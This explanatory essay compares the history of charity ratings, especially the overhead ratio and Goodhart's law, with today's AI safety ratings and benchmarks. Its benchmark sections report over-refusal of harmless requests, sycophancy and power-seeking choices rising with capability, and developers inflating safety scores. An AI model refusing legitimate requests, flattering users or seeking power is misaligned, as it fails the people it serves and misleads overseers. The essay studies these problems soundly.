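# What AI safety ratings can learn from the history of charity evaluators

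## How charities and AI developers are rated

Charity evaluators examine nonprofits and publish their assessments as stars, letter grades, pass marks or a short list of recommendations, to help donors decide where to give. In the United States they have existed in some form for more than a century. Since 2023, a handful of nonprofits, university groups and companies have begun to publish AI safety ratings, which grade the developers of large AI models, or the models themselves, on safety and on openness about it. Both groups are raters, meaning that they grade organisations that do not own them and publish the results for people who could not easily assess those organisations themselves.

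AI raters could repeat a mistake that charity raters made. Charity raters began with figures that were easy to collect, above all the share of spending that goes to overhead. Charities then cut or relabelled costs to look better on that figure, and the raters have since been moving towards measuring results, slowly and at different speeds. Whether AI ratings go the same way depends a good deal on what each rater examines and whom it serves.

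### Form 990 and the overhead ratio

Most American charity ratings draw on Form 990, the annual tax return that US nonprofits file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). According to Charity Navigator, one of the largest raters, organisations with more than $200,000 in gross receipts, or more than $500,000 in assets, file the standard twelve-page version. Smaller ones can file a four-page version, and the smallest, with under $50,000 in receipts, answer eight questions online. On the standard form, a charity reports its finances, how many of its board members are independent, whether anyone has diverted its assets, and whether it has a whistleblower policy.

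Charity Navigator says it relies on the form because it is the only financial document that charities must by law make public. Every filer follows the same instructions, so a rater can compare a food bank's figures with an opera company's. Charities took time to get used to sharing their returns, though. When Charity Navigator launched in 2002, it asked the largest US charities for their three latest returns, and only about a third provided them, according to *Rating the charity raters* (Rogers, 2016). Ratings also lag, because charities often file eight to ten months after their financial year ends and the data takes another three or four months to reach Charity Navigator. A new rating may therefore describe a financial year that ended a year earlier.

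Raters have most often used these accounts to calculate the overhead ratio, which is administrative plus fundraising spending divided by total spending. A charity that spends $800,000 on its programs (the clinics, shelters or classes it exists to run), $100,000 on administration and $100,000 on fundraising has an overhead of $200,000 out of $1,000,000, or 20%. Its program expense ratio is one minus that, or 80%. Anyone can calculate the program expense ratio from the tax form in a minute. Charity Navigator tells donors to turn to page 10, find line 25, and divide the program services column by the total expenses column. A result of 80% is unremarkable, since seven in ten charities on Charity Navigator's site spend at least 70% on programs.

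The sum is simple, but the charity has to judge how to classify its spending. It decides how to split a salary between categories, based on how the employee spends the working week. If an employee earns $50,000 and spends 60% of the time on programs and 40% on fundraising, the charity reports $30,000 of program spending and $20,000 of fundraising.

The economist Jonathan Meer writes in *Are overhead costs a good guide for charitable giving?* that the overhead ratio is the most commonly used metric for ranking charities, and that its main merit is that it makes them easy to compare. It can also help identify a charity that spends nearly everything on its own staff and fundraising, but Meer considers it a crude measure for most charities.

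### Five charity raters

The imaginary charity with the 20% overhead ratio would get a different sort of answer from each of the main American raters.

The BBB Wise Giving Alliance is the oldest, counting its predecessors. It is an independent nonprofit that licenses its name from the Better Business Bureau, a network that reports on businesses. It checks charities against 20 standards in areas such as governance, finances and fundraising, and reports which ones each charity meets, without grading or ranking. The Alliance's *Wise Giving Wednesday* explains the two standards that concern spending. At least 65% of a charity's total expenses must go to programs, and its fundraising must cost no more than 35% of the donations it brings in. If the charity in the example raised $500,000 in donations this way, its $100,000 of fundraising comes to 20%, and it passes both tests. It would also pass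 the first test with 66% on programs, because the Alliance does not distinguish between charities above the threshold. For its financial checks, the Alliance generally prefers audited accounts to Form 990 because they are more reliable and easier to compare. It also collects a questionnaire and unpublished material from each charity, and shows the charity a draft before publishing. It covers about 1,500 charities that raise money nationally, while regional bureaus report on about 8,000 local ones.

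CharityWatch, which began in 1992 as the American Institute of Philanthropy, grades large national charities from A+ to F. CharityWatch's *Our Charity Rating Process* bases the grade on two numbers, the percentage of spending that goes to programs and the cost of raising $100. If CharityWatch's analysts accept the example charity's figures, its 80% earns an A, its cost of $20 to raise $100 earns a B, and CharityWatch averages the two. The analysts read audited accounts, tax forms and state filings, and they recalculate figures where they think a charity's bookkeeping makes it look better than it should. They also mark down a charity that holds more than three years' budget in reserve. This takes many hours per charity, and the published guide rates only hundreds of charities.

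It is doubtful whether GuideStar should count as a rater. It started in 1994 and released the first searchable electronic database of nonprofits in 1996. In February 2019 it merged with Foundation Center, a research body on philanthropy, to form Candid (Candid, *Foundation Center and GuideStar Join Forces to Become a New Nonprofit Entity*, 2019). The database holds profiles of more than 2.9 million current and past nonprofits, but a member of Candid's staff has told a reader that GuideStar does not evaluate organisations. Candid does award seals, from Bronze to Platinum, which donors may mistake for marks of quality. The level depends on how much information a nonprofit provides, so the example charity could earn Platinum with overhead of 20% or 60% if it filled in the fields.

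John (Pat) Dugan founded Charity Navigator in 2001 after he couldn't find a source to reassure him about charities. He had grown rich in 1998 when his pharmaceutical-sales company went public, and he wanted to give some of the money away, but scandals at two well-known charities, United Way and Covenant House, had made him wary, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charity Navigator Founder Hands Control to Tech Savvy Successor*. Charity Navigator now rates more than 225,000 charities from zero to four stars, free of charge to them and to donors. Rating that many requires a formula. Charity Navigator's *Giving with Confidence* (2026) describes 49 metrics in four groups: finance and accountability, impact, leadership, and workplace culture. The data comes from Form 990 and from the charities themselves. Program spending is one of the metrics, with a threshold of 70%.

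GiveWell would find the 20% of little use, because its researchers would want to know what the $800,000 had achieved. Two of its founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left jobs in finance in 2007 to run it full time. They and six friends had been trying to find out where their own donations would do most good, and GiveWell's *Our Story* (2018) says that useful information on whether charities' work succeeds was rarely public. GiveWell's *How We Work* names four criteria for a top charity: evidence that the program saves or improves lives, the amount of good per dollar, the charity's ability to use more money, and transparency. GiveWell currently has only four Top Charities, among them the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides insecticide-treated nets. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), it directed $427 million in the year to January 2026, 29% to those four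 and the rest to other programs it judged highly cost-effective. It publishes no grade for the charities it passes over, and absence from the list does not mean that a charity failed.

### The AI raters

Some AI raters grade companies on their documents and practices, and others grade models on how they behave in tests.

The best-known rating of AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition rates nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains. These range from present harms to what the Institute calls existential safety, meaning a company's plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people. The evidence comes from a survey that companies can choose to answer and from public material, such as research papers, policies and the technical summaries that developers publish with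 their models. A panel of seven experts assigns letter grades based on this evidence. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The three that failed were xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, also grades companies, but more narrowly, on how they manage risk. It looks at how a developer identifies dangers, decides how much risk to accept, and stays within that limit. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use their models. It is the closest AI equivalent to Candid's seals and should be read with the same caution, since a developer could disclose a great deal about a dangerous model.

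Three other bodies test the models directly. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, attacks models to test their safeguards. Gray Swan, a security company, does similar work and runs public contests in which outsiders try to make models misbehave. Artificial Analysis publishes rankings of many models based on the same sets of questions and tasks. Its main index measures ability, so it is the least like a safety rating of the three, though readers often find it in the same places as the others.

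The two kinds overlap in practice. The Future of Life Institute's panel sees safety test results as well as policies, and the Institute tells Mistral to improve its weak performance on such tests, among other things.

### Proxies, outcomes and Goodhart's law

Almost none of these raters directly observe what they care about. They use a proxy measure, something easy to observe that stands in for it. The overhead ratio, for example, is a proxy for how much good a charity does with its money. An outcome measure looks at the effect itself, such as deaths prevented or children who can read. A charity can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other. Meer argues that a charity with low overhead that fails in its mission deserves no more credit than one with higher overhead that succeeds. A weakness of outcome measures is that someone has to estimate them. GiveWell expects the programs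 it funded in 2025 to save about 86,000 lives, a figure based on research into what such programs usually achieve rather than a count of survivors.

Almost everything that raters now use to judge AI developers is a proxy for the outcome, which is the harm caused or avoided once people are using a model. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, so it shows only what the company has promised. A test result is closer to the outcome because it records what a model did, but only in a test. Raters could in principle count incidents of everyday harm, but they cannot wait for the catastrophes that most worry the Future of Life Institute to happen before rating developers.

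Proxies also tend to stop tracking what they used to track once people use them as targets. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about British monetary policy in 1975. A low overhead ratio may once have been a fair sign of careful management. But when donations depend on it, a charity can lower the ratio by going without a bookkeeper it needs or by recording part of a salary as program spending, and neither change helps anyone it serves. Similarly, an AI developer could write a better policy document without changing how it operates, or train a model on questions that resemble a known test.

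### Where the comparison is weak

Charity Navigator rates more than 225,000 organisations, while the AI Safety Index rates nine. At its scale, Charity Navigator has to use formulas and standard forms, and researchers can study the results statistically. The people who compile the AI Safety Index can read everything each company has published and ask it questions, but they will never have enough cases for statistics. In this respect the Index is more like CharityWatch, whose analysts rate a few hundred charities, than Charity Navigator.

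There is also no Form 990 for AI safety, meaning no public return that every developer completes each year to the same instructions. The Institute's researchers rely on what each company has chosen, or been required, to disclose. They also work on a shorter schedule, and the summer 2026 edition, which included evidence up to June 3, appeared in July. A charity rating can lag the charity's accounts by a year without much loss because charities change slowly, but an AI developer may release several models in that time.

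Charity ratings and AI safety ratings also have different readers. Donors look up charity ratings to decide where to give, and can act on a four-star rating the same evening. They need the help because the service goes to somebody else. A person who pays for a mosquito net, for example, never sees whether it arrived. People who pay for an AI model use it themselves and soon find out whether it works. They cannot see the risk it poses to others, and may not consider that risk when choosing a model. The Future of Life Institute therefore addresses its Index to policymakers and the public, and hopes to influence companies through their reputations. This influence is less direct than that of donors choosing where to give, and perhaps weaker.

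The largest difference is who can get hurt. A bad charity mostly wastes its donors' money and leaves people without help they should have had. Some charities have harmed people in their care, but they rarely threaten strangers. An unsafe AI model might harm people who have never heard of its developer, for example if someone used it to break into a hospital's computers or make a pathogen. A rater that is right about most charities is useful to donors, but being right about most of nine AI developers is much less reassuring, because any one of them could harm strangers.

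## Choosing a measure: what the overhead ratio did to charities

Charity raters had decent reasons for choosing the overhead ratio. William Aramony, the head of United Way of America, had defrauded it of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and New Era, a Ponzi scheme, collapsed after raising $500 million from donors. *Anatomy of the Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Lecy and Searing, 2014) links scandals like these to the demand that charities disclose their finances. Tax returns soon became easy to obtain, and they showed how a charity divided its money but little about what the money achieved. The ratio reduced each return to a single number, and by the late 1990s donors were relying on it as a stand-in for effectiveness.

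Donors who checked the ratio could avoid some real frauds. Lecy and Searing's example is Cancer Fund of America, which spent more than two thirds of its budget on fundraising, and 13 times as much on salaries for its founder's relatives as on programs. In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) joined every state in charging it and three related charities with taking more than $187 million from donors by deception. Their professional fundraisers often kept 85% or more of each donation. The ratio is only useful if the accounts are honest, though, and the FTC alleged that these charities had overstated their donated goods to look more efficient.

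### The starvation cycle

Most charities are nowhere near that extreme, but they could still gain by looking a little leaner than their rivals. *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, by Gregory and Howard (2009) of the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for nonprofits, describes a cycle that starts with funders who expect unrealistically low overhead. Charities feel pressure to conform, so they spend too little on overhead or report less than they spend. Funders then see the low figures, conclude that their expectations were reasonable, and ask charities to do more with less.

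Lecy and Searing put more weight on competition between charities, which they compare to a price war. Suppose two food charities each have overhead of 22%. One lowers its overhead to 18% by leaving its bookkeeper's post empty, and advertises the new figure. Donors start to favour it, so the other charity makes a similar cut. Now neither has an advantage, donors see 18% as normal, and the next round of cuts starts from there. Gregory and Howard liken this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each charity does better by cutting, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had cut.

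Expectations had become strict by the time Gregory and Howard wrote. In a 2001 survey by the BBB Wise Giving Alliance, more than half of American adults thought overhead should be 20% or less. They also ranked overhead and financial transparency above the success of a charity's programs when deciding whether to give. Government funders could be stricter still. None of the government contracts at the four youth charities Gregory and Howard studied allowed more than 15% for indirect costs such as finance and human resources. One Bridgespan client calculated that administering a government grant used up about 31% of the grant's value, but the funder had allowed only 13%.

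Gregory and Howard draw on the Nonprofit Overhead Cost Study, a five-year project by the Urban Institute and Indiana University, for examples of the damage. Its researchers found computers that didn't work, employees without the training their jobs required, and furniture so worn that movers refused to move it. At a youth network that Gregory and Howard studied, program staff spent a quarter of their time collecting data by hand, and one employee spent half of hers typing results into an outdated database. Such a charity struggles to find out whether its programs work. Funders often wanted evidence of results before they would pay for better systems, so a charity that had economised on record-keeping could not easily produce the evidence that might have replaced the ratio.

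This is a persuasive description of how the cycle could work, but much of the evidence comes from interviews and a few cases, gathered by consultants whose clients were often short of infrastructure. It doesn't establish how common the problem was.

### Twenty-two years of tax returns

Lecy and Searing checked whether reported overhead had fallen. They used 288,160 Form 990 returns from the tax authority's sample for 1985 to 2007. The sample grew from about 6,000 returns a year to more than 15,000. They estimated how the average overhead ratio in each later year differed from its 1985 level, controlling for a charity's revenue and field of work.

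By 2000, the overhead ratio was 2.4 percentage points lower than in 1985. The gap reached 3.0 points in 2003 and narrowed to 2.5 in 2007, when the median organisation reported overhead of 14.8%. This fall is modest for any one charity. Lecy and Searing estimate it at about $26,000 a year for a nonprofit with $1 million in revenue. It is also small compared with the differences between charities, since year, size and field together explain less than 5% of the variation in the ratio.

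Administrative costs fell by more than the total suggests. Before any controls, they fell by 3.8 percentage points as a share of spending, while fundraising costs rose by 1.2 points. This shift from running the charity towards competing for money is roughly what a price war among charities would produce.

Lecy and Searing also found that professional fees (payments to accountants, lawyers and outside fundraisers) and wages for ordinary staff fell most as a share of spending. Executive pay rose, while benefits and everyday operating costs changed little. These figures cover the whole organisation, including program staff, so they do not prove that the cuts fell on the back office. Some charities may have hired their own accountants instead of paying outside firms, or given program managers executive titles.

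The tax authority's sample contains too many large nonprofits to represent the whole sector. Lecy and Searing therefore compared a nearly complete set of returns from 1998 with one from 2003, matching groups of nonprofits by size. Reported overhead also fell in this comparison among nonprofits with revenue above $100,000, so the sampling probably did not create the trend.

They could not tell how much of the fall was real and how much was relabelling, and they assume that both played a part. A downward trend also does not prove that donors' expectations caused it, since cheaper office technology might have reduced administrative costs too.

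Charity Navigator's ratings may have reinforced the starvation cycle, but they did not start it. Reported overhead had already fallen by 2.6 points by 2001, the year before Charity Navigator launched, and the fall levelled off and partly reversed during its first years. Most of the drop, 1.9 points, had happened by 1993, before GuideStar existed. The predecessors of the BBB Wise Giving Alliance were already assessing charities by then, so the dates do not rule out an influence from earlier raters. Many funders already cared about overhead when Charity Navigator adopted it as a measure. When the Overhead Cost Study's researchers asked charities about pressure over their costs, 36% reported it from government agencies, 30% from donors and 24% from foundations.

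### Why donors dislike overhead

The cycle only works if donors punish high overhead. Meer's *Are overhead costs a good guide for charitable giving?* reviews several studies showing that they do. In workplace giving campaigns, people were less likely to give to a charity after its overhead ratio went up, and those who did give gave less. Another study used a website where teachers ask for money for classroom projects. The site added its own costs to each request, and donors avoided projects where these were high relative to the request, even though the costs had nothing to do with the project's quality.

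The economists Uri Gneezy, Elizabeth Keenan and Ayelet Gneezy wanted to know what exactly donors object to. Uri Gneezy describes their 2014 experiment in Behavioral Scientist's *The Psychology of Overhead Aversion*. An education foundation wrote to 40,000 Americans who had given to similar causes in the previous five years, asking for help with a new program that cost $20,000. The researchers divided the recipients at random into four groups of 10,000:

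- The control group received a plain request.
- The seed group also learned that a private donor had already given $10,000.
- The match group learned that the donor's $10,000 would match new donations, dollar for dollar.
- The overhead-free group learned that the $10,000 would cover all the overhead, so that every further dollar would go to the program.

According to Meer, the overhead-free letter raised three times as much as the plain one and twice as much as either of the other two. Most of the increase came from more people giving rather than from larger gifts. Yet the seed letter and the overhead-free letter described the same $10,000 gift to the same program, so labelling the gift as payment for overhead did not make the foundation any more efficient.

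Gneezy concludes that donors care who pays for overhead as well as how large it is, because they like to feel that their own money went straight to the cause. If he is right, explaining to donors why charities need accountants will have only a limited effect. But the experiment involved a single foundation, and nobody chose between charities with different ratios, so we can't tell from it how strongly donors respond to a rating.

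Some charities already raise money this way. At charity: water, a separate group of private donors pays for overhead, so the charity can promise to spend all other donations on its projects. Gneezy recommends the approach to fundraisers. Lecy and Searing call it misleading, because the charities that use it spend about as much on overhead as others do. Both have a point, since the approach raises money for the charity that uses it but also encourages donors to think that a good charity costs nothing to run.

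### Does low overhead predict good results?

In 2013, the heads of the BBB Wise Giving Alliance, GuideStar and Charity Navigator published an open letter to American donors, known as the "Overhead Myth" letter. In it, Taylor, Harold and Berger (2013) called the share of spending on overhead "a poor measure of a charity's performance". They asked donors to consider transparency, governance, leadership and results, and said that many charities should spend more on overhead, such as training and evaluation. They wrote that the ratio could still help to identify fraud and poor financial management at the extremes. It could have warned donors about Cancer Fund of America, for example. The following year the three organisations also wrote to charities, urging them to manage towards results and to educate their funders (BBB Wise Giving Alliance, *Charities Urged to Crush Overhead Myth*, 2014).

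The letter had little direct evidence behind it. On its back page, Taylor and colleagues reported that average overhead was 11.5% at the charities GiveWell reviewed and recommended in 2011, and 10.8% at those it reviewed but did not recommend. A difference of 0.7 percentage points among charities selected by one rater proves very little, and Meer calls the finding merely suggestive. Still, it gives donors no reason to choose a charity with 10% overhead over one with 12%.

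A better argument is that the ratio is an average over last year's spending, whereas a donor wants to know what the next donation will do. Two charities with identical tax returns, each showing overhead of 20%, may use another $100 differently. One that has already paid its rent and its accountant may be able to spend nearly all of it on programs, while the other may need to hire a manager before it can expand at all.

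Very low overhead may also be a warning sign. Lecy and Searing cite research from 1991 which found that charities in the lowest fifth for administrative spending were more vulnerable to financial shocks. They knew of no solid research connecting low overhead with better performance. Such research is difficult, they explain, because well-run organisations tend to do many things well at once and the harm from underinvestment may take years to appear. So nobody has shown that spending more on administration generally makes a charity better. Outside the extremes, donors learn very little about effectiveness from the ratio.

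### Questions for any proxy

Raters could have anticipated much of this by asking three simple questions about the ratio before they adopted it. The first is whether the number can improve while progress toward the goal gets worse, as happens when a charity lays off the person who checks whether its programs work. The second is whether chasing the number uses up something the goal depends on, which for charities meant staff, training and records. The third is whether the number is comparable across organisations. Lecy and Searing found that human services charities reported overhead ratios about 11 points lower than arts charities of the same size, although the ratio had looked comparable. That gap is more than four times the ratio's whole fall since 1985.

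An AI safety rating could count how many safety policies each developer has published. The count would be quick to compile, and it would identify a developer that had published nothing, just as overhead can identify the worst charities. Among developers that have published policies, it would be a worse measure than overhead. A developer could raise its count by splitting one safety framework into three documents, and could weaken a promise in a revised version without lowering its count. Writing policies costs little compared with training a model, but a serious one would probably take up the time of the people who run the safety tests, since they are best placed to write it. If a vague policy counts for as much as a strict one, a cautious legal department will prefer the vague one. The counts would also not be comparable, because one company may put into a single long document what another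 spreads over six web pages.

The rate at which a model refuses harmful requests is a stronger candidate, because it measures something the model does. But a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar flaw in R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Always answering "unsafe" earns 0.690 out of 1, which beats five of the 21 models they tested, because 53% of the records are unsafe and the scoring formula gives no direct credit for recognising a safe one.

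Real models show a milder version of the same tendency. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. The models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Part of a high refusal score may therefore reflect general caution, and that caution can prevent a pharmacist asking about lethal doses, or a security team testing its own network, from getting help that could prevent harm. But customers notice when a model turns down reasonable requests, and they complain or leave, whereas donors never saw the broken computers. A race towards more refusals therefore seems less likely than the race towards lower overhead was.

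A refusal rate can also rise while the most dangerous behaviour gets worse, because it combines very different requests. HarmBench, a widely used test, has 400 requests. Of these, 100 are for copyrighted text and 56 concern chemical or biological harm, according to Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. If a model refused 30 more of the copyright requests but complied with 20 more of the chemical and biological ones, its refusal rate would rise. Stewart and colleagues found that a single tendency to refuse could not account for the results of 81 models. They predicted the results better by assuming separate tendencies for direct requests, requests buried in a longer scenario, and copyright requests.

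Even a stable refusal rate says little about how much harm reaches the world. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. They propose a simple correction for how often people make each kind of request:

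estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests of each of two kinds. If the first kind makes up one in 10,000 real requests and the second makes up one in 100, then in every million requests the model will comply with about five harmful requests of the first kind and 500 of the second. Adjusting for frequency still leaves out severity, which matters a great deal if the rarer kind is about pathogens.

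Refusal rates that developers each measure in their own way are as hard to compare as charities' overhead ratios were. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) scored 13 open models' answers to one set of harmful prompts in five ways, each borrowed from an established benchmark. Depending on the scoring method, the share of the same answers counted as unsafe ranged from about 12% to 97%. When they repeated this with other prompts, some of the safest and least safe models stayed near the top or bottom of the ranking, but one in the middle moved by as many as nine places.

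### Safety scores that track capability

Another reason to be careful with overhead as a measure is that it partly ranks charities by size. Lecy and Searing found that median overhead declines as charities grow beyond about $550,000 in revenue, probably because large organisations spread their fixed costs. AI safety tests may similarly rank models partly by capability, their general ability to answer questions and complete tasks.

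Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, were the first to check this across many safety benchmarks. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the weighting that best captured the differences between models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

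For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. Some of their results follow, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

| Test | What it looks at | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
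| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike regardless of age, gender and race | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

A developer can thus raise its score on several safety tests just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when someone presents such gains in capability as progress on safety. Their figures also show how hard it is to guess which tests can be passed this way. More capable models tend to know more about what is ethical, for example, but they also tend to flatter users more.

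A test that tracks capability can still be useful. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful whatever the cause, and the cause may not matter to a user choosing a model. But a rater that wants to reward developers for their work on safety needs a measure that does not improve automatically with each new model. The same growth in capability may also make a model more dangerous when misused. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability does not guarantee a good test either, since a badly designed test might not track anything.

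Newer research has mostly confirmed the concern. In the larger study by Desai and colleagues, tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. Refusal tests were an exception, although model rankings often differed from one refusal test to another. In one question from BBQ, a test of bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly, and the study found that rankings on BBQ's accuracy score resembled those on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. For recent commercial releases, developers often report this accuracy score as their only measure of bias.

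Wang and colleagues found that the scoring formula can affect how closely a safety score tracks general knowledge. On R-Judge, the headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge. When they counted only how often a model correctly recognised safe records, the correlation dropped to 0.16. They also compared R-Judge with AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes when it acts as an agent. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest of 18 on AgentHarm and worst at recognising safe records. It may have done well on AgentHarm partly because it couldn't finish the tasks. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse on science questions but was among the less safe models.

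Wang and colleagues initially tested seven models and saw what looked like a clear trade-off between recognising safe records and refraining from harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Ratings that cover only a few developers may have the same problem. A strong pattern among the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, for example, could easily be due to chance.

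## Moving from spending ratios to outcomes

Charity Navigator rated charities on their finances alone for its first nine years. In 2013 its chief executive signed the "Overhead Myth" letter, and the organisation announced that results would eventually count towards its stars. Results first counted in 2020, for fewer than one in a hundred of the charities it rated. Most charities had no results to rate, and collecting them cost more than the charities or their funders wanted to pay.

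### A false start

In September 2011, Charity Navigator took a first step beyond finances by also scoring accountability and transparency, using tax returns and charities' websites. According to Alliance magazine (2011), 660 of about 1,500 four-star charities lost that rating, while 330 others gained it. At least a couple of charities a day wrote in to say they had changed their practices to comply. This was encouraging, but a board can adopt a conflict-of-interest policy in a single meeting, and donors still couldn't tell from the ratings whether a charity's programs worked.

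The next stage, known as CN 3.0, was supposed to deal with results. Analysts began by asking 14 yes-or-no questions about more than 200 charities for children and families, such as whether the charity had a plausible account of how its work would achieve its goals, and whether it published evaluations at least every five years. They were checking whether each charity was trying to find out if its programs worked, not whether the programs did work. Even so, Ken Berger, then the chief executive, described the findings to The Chronicle of Philanthropy as "a sea of red Xs". Roca, which helps young men who have been in gangs, passed eight of the 14, many more than most.

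Berger later wrote in Alliance magazine that perhaps 90% of the 2,000 or so charities surveyed had not replied. They had little reason to, because the answers did not yet affect their star ratings. Complying could also be expensive. One four-star children's charity told the Chronicle that it would have to hire a full-time employee to collect the data, and that many of its clients moved too often to track.

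Berger noticed that funders increasingly demanded evidence of outcomes but rarely paid for the systems needed to produce it. He worried that charities were responding by relabelling their outputs (the services they deliver) as outcomes. GuideStar ran into a similar problem after it introduced a platinum seal in 2016 for nonprofits that share figures on their results. Most of the first 1,400 or so recipients reported outputs, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Results Are Us* (2017). One of them, a fund for women's rights groups, listed the number of grants it had made and their total value.

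Charity Navigator put CN 3.0 on hold in January 2016. It explained on its website that "most organizations are not yet truly working on a results basis", as quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charity Navigator Must Grow Up or Shut Down*. This was probably true, and the starvation cycle may have been one cause. But while the project was on hold, charities could not gain a star by measuring their results.

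Charity Navigator revised its financial measures that year instead. Until then, a charity that reported any administrative or fundraising costs could not get a perfect score. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *27% of Groups Scored by Charity Navigator Will See Ratings Change* (2016) explains that charities could now earn full marks for program spending by devoting at least 85% of their budget to programs. Charity Navigator also began to average most of its financial measures over three years, so that a single large purchase, such as a new database, would lower a charity's score less. Of the 8,000 charities it rated, 19% gained a star and 8% lost one.

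Charity Navigator also made allowances for different kinds of charity. According to Wegner CPAs' *Improving your Rating on Charity Navigator*, a museum could spend a larger share of its budget on administration than a food pantry and still get full marks for that measure. These allowances probably predate the 2016 revision, since the same guide lists revenue growth as a measure, which the revision dropped. They were sensible because overhead differs greatly between fields, but they only made the ratio fairer, and a museum with acceptable overhead might still be a bad museum.

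### Buying the data

Charity Navigator eventually acquired its first large set of impact ratings by buying ImpactMatters, the organisation that produced them. Economist Dean Karlan and his former student Elijah Goldberg had founded ImpactMatters in 2015 to estimate how much good charities do per dollar. They started with detailed audits of individual charities and launched with ratings of four. They hoped to combine GiveWell's rigour with Charity Navigator's scale, but charities did not see how an audit would help them raise money, according to Devex's *This organization aims to change how impact is measured and funded*.

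ImpactMatters then switched to a method that required much less from charities. Its staff set benchmarks for each type of program and relied mostly on public information and existing research. By November 2019 they had rated more than 1,000 charities in eight causes, including hunger, health and clean water. They left out advocacy and research groups because they had no method for rating them, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *New Ratings Site Measures Charity Impact, Goes Beyond Financial Data* (2019) reported.

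Charity Navigator bought ImpactMatters in October 2020, two months after expanding its new rating system, Encompass. Encompass processed tax returns automatically, which raised the number of rated charities from about 9,000 to about 160,000. ImpactMatters contributed impact ratings for about 1,100 of them. For those charities, impact made up 60% of the score and finance and accountability the rest, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charity Navigator Bolsters Its Ability to Measure Charity Results, Not Just Spending* (2020). Michael Thatcher, who had succeeded Berger, said that financial measures might count for less in future but would never disappear, because people wanted to see them.

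Encompass and the older star ratings ran side by side until Charity Navigator merged them in November 2022 (Charity Navigator, 2022). In September 2023, it stopped scoring the shares of spending that go to administration and to fundraising. The latest version of the ratings, from spring 2026, has 49 metrics. Charity Navigator used to give charities credit simply for answering its questions about leadership and about feedback from the people they serve. It now scores the quality of the answers, according to its *Spring 2026 Rating Methodology Update* (2026).

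The 2026 version also includes a reporting tool from True Impact, which has spent 20 years helping nonprofits measure outcomes. Charity Navigator first opened the tool to 500 charities. Charity Navigator's *The 2026 New Enhanced Encompass Rating System* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for full integration. Arts and advocacy groups can also use the tool, according to The NonProfit Times' *Charity Navigator Updates Key Ratings System*. When announcing the partnership, Charity Navigator conceded that earlier attempts in the field to report outcomes at scale had often oversimplified them.

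### How much overhead still counts

Charity Navigator still counts overhead in its ratings, though accounts differ on how much. It scores the program expense percentage of every charity that has a finance and accountability score, and it scores larger charities that depend on donors on how efficiently they raise money. The Chronicle reported, not quite accurately, that the 2023 changes removed overhead from the ratings. One of Charity Navigator's own help pages refers to ratios for program, administrative and fundraising expenses, although Charity Navigator has dropped the last two. The 2026 update added metrics without removing any part of the earlier ratings.

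Charities are under less pressure to economise on overhead than before, however. Charity Navigator has lowered its target for program spending from 85% to 70%, so a charity with overhead of 20% should gain nothing by cutting it to 10%. A charity that spends less than half its budget on programs gets no points for any financial measure, according to Wegner CPAs' *Improving Your Charity Navigator Rating*. Charity Navigator now uses the ratio mainly to catch outliers, the use that the Overhead Myth letter defended.

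The spending ratio matters most for charities that have no other scores. In 2020, program spending was worth 25 of the 100 points for finance and accountability, according to *Charity Navigator launches new system for rating nonprofit efficiency, effectiveness*. It made up a tenth of the total score for a charity that also had an impact score, but a quarter for a charity rated on finance and accountability alone. By the time of Wegner CPAs' later guide, impact officially counted for 50% of a rating, but if a charity had no impact score, Charity Navigator redistributed that 50% among the areas it could score.

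### Scoring a meal

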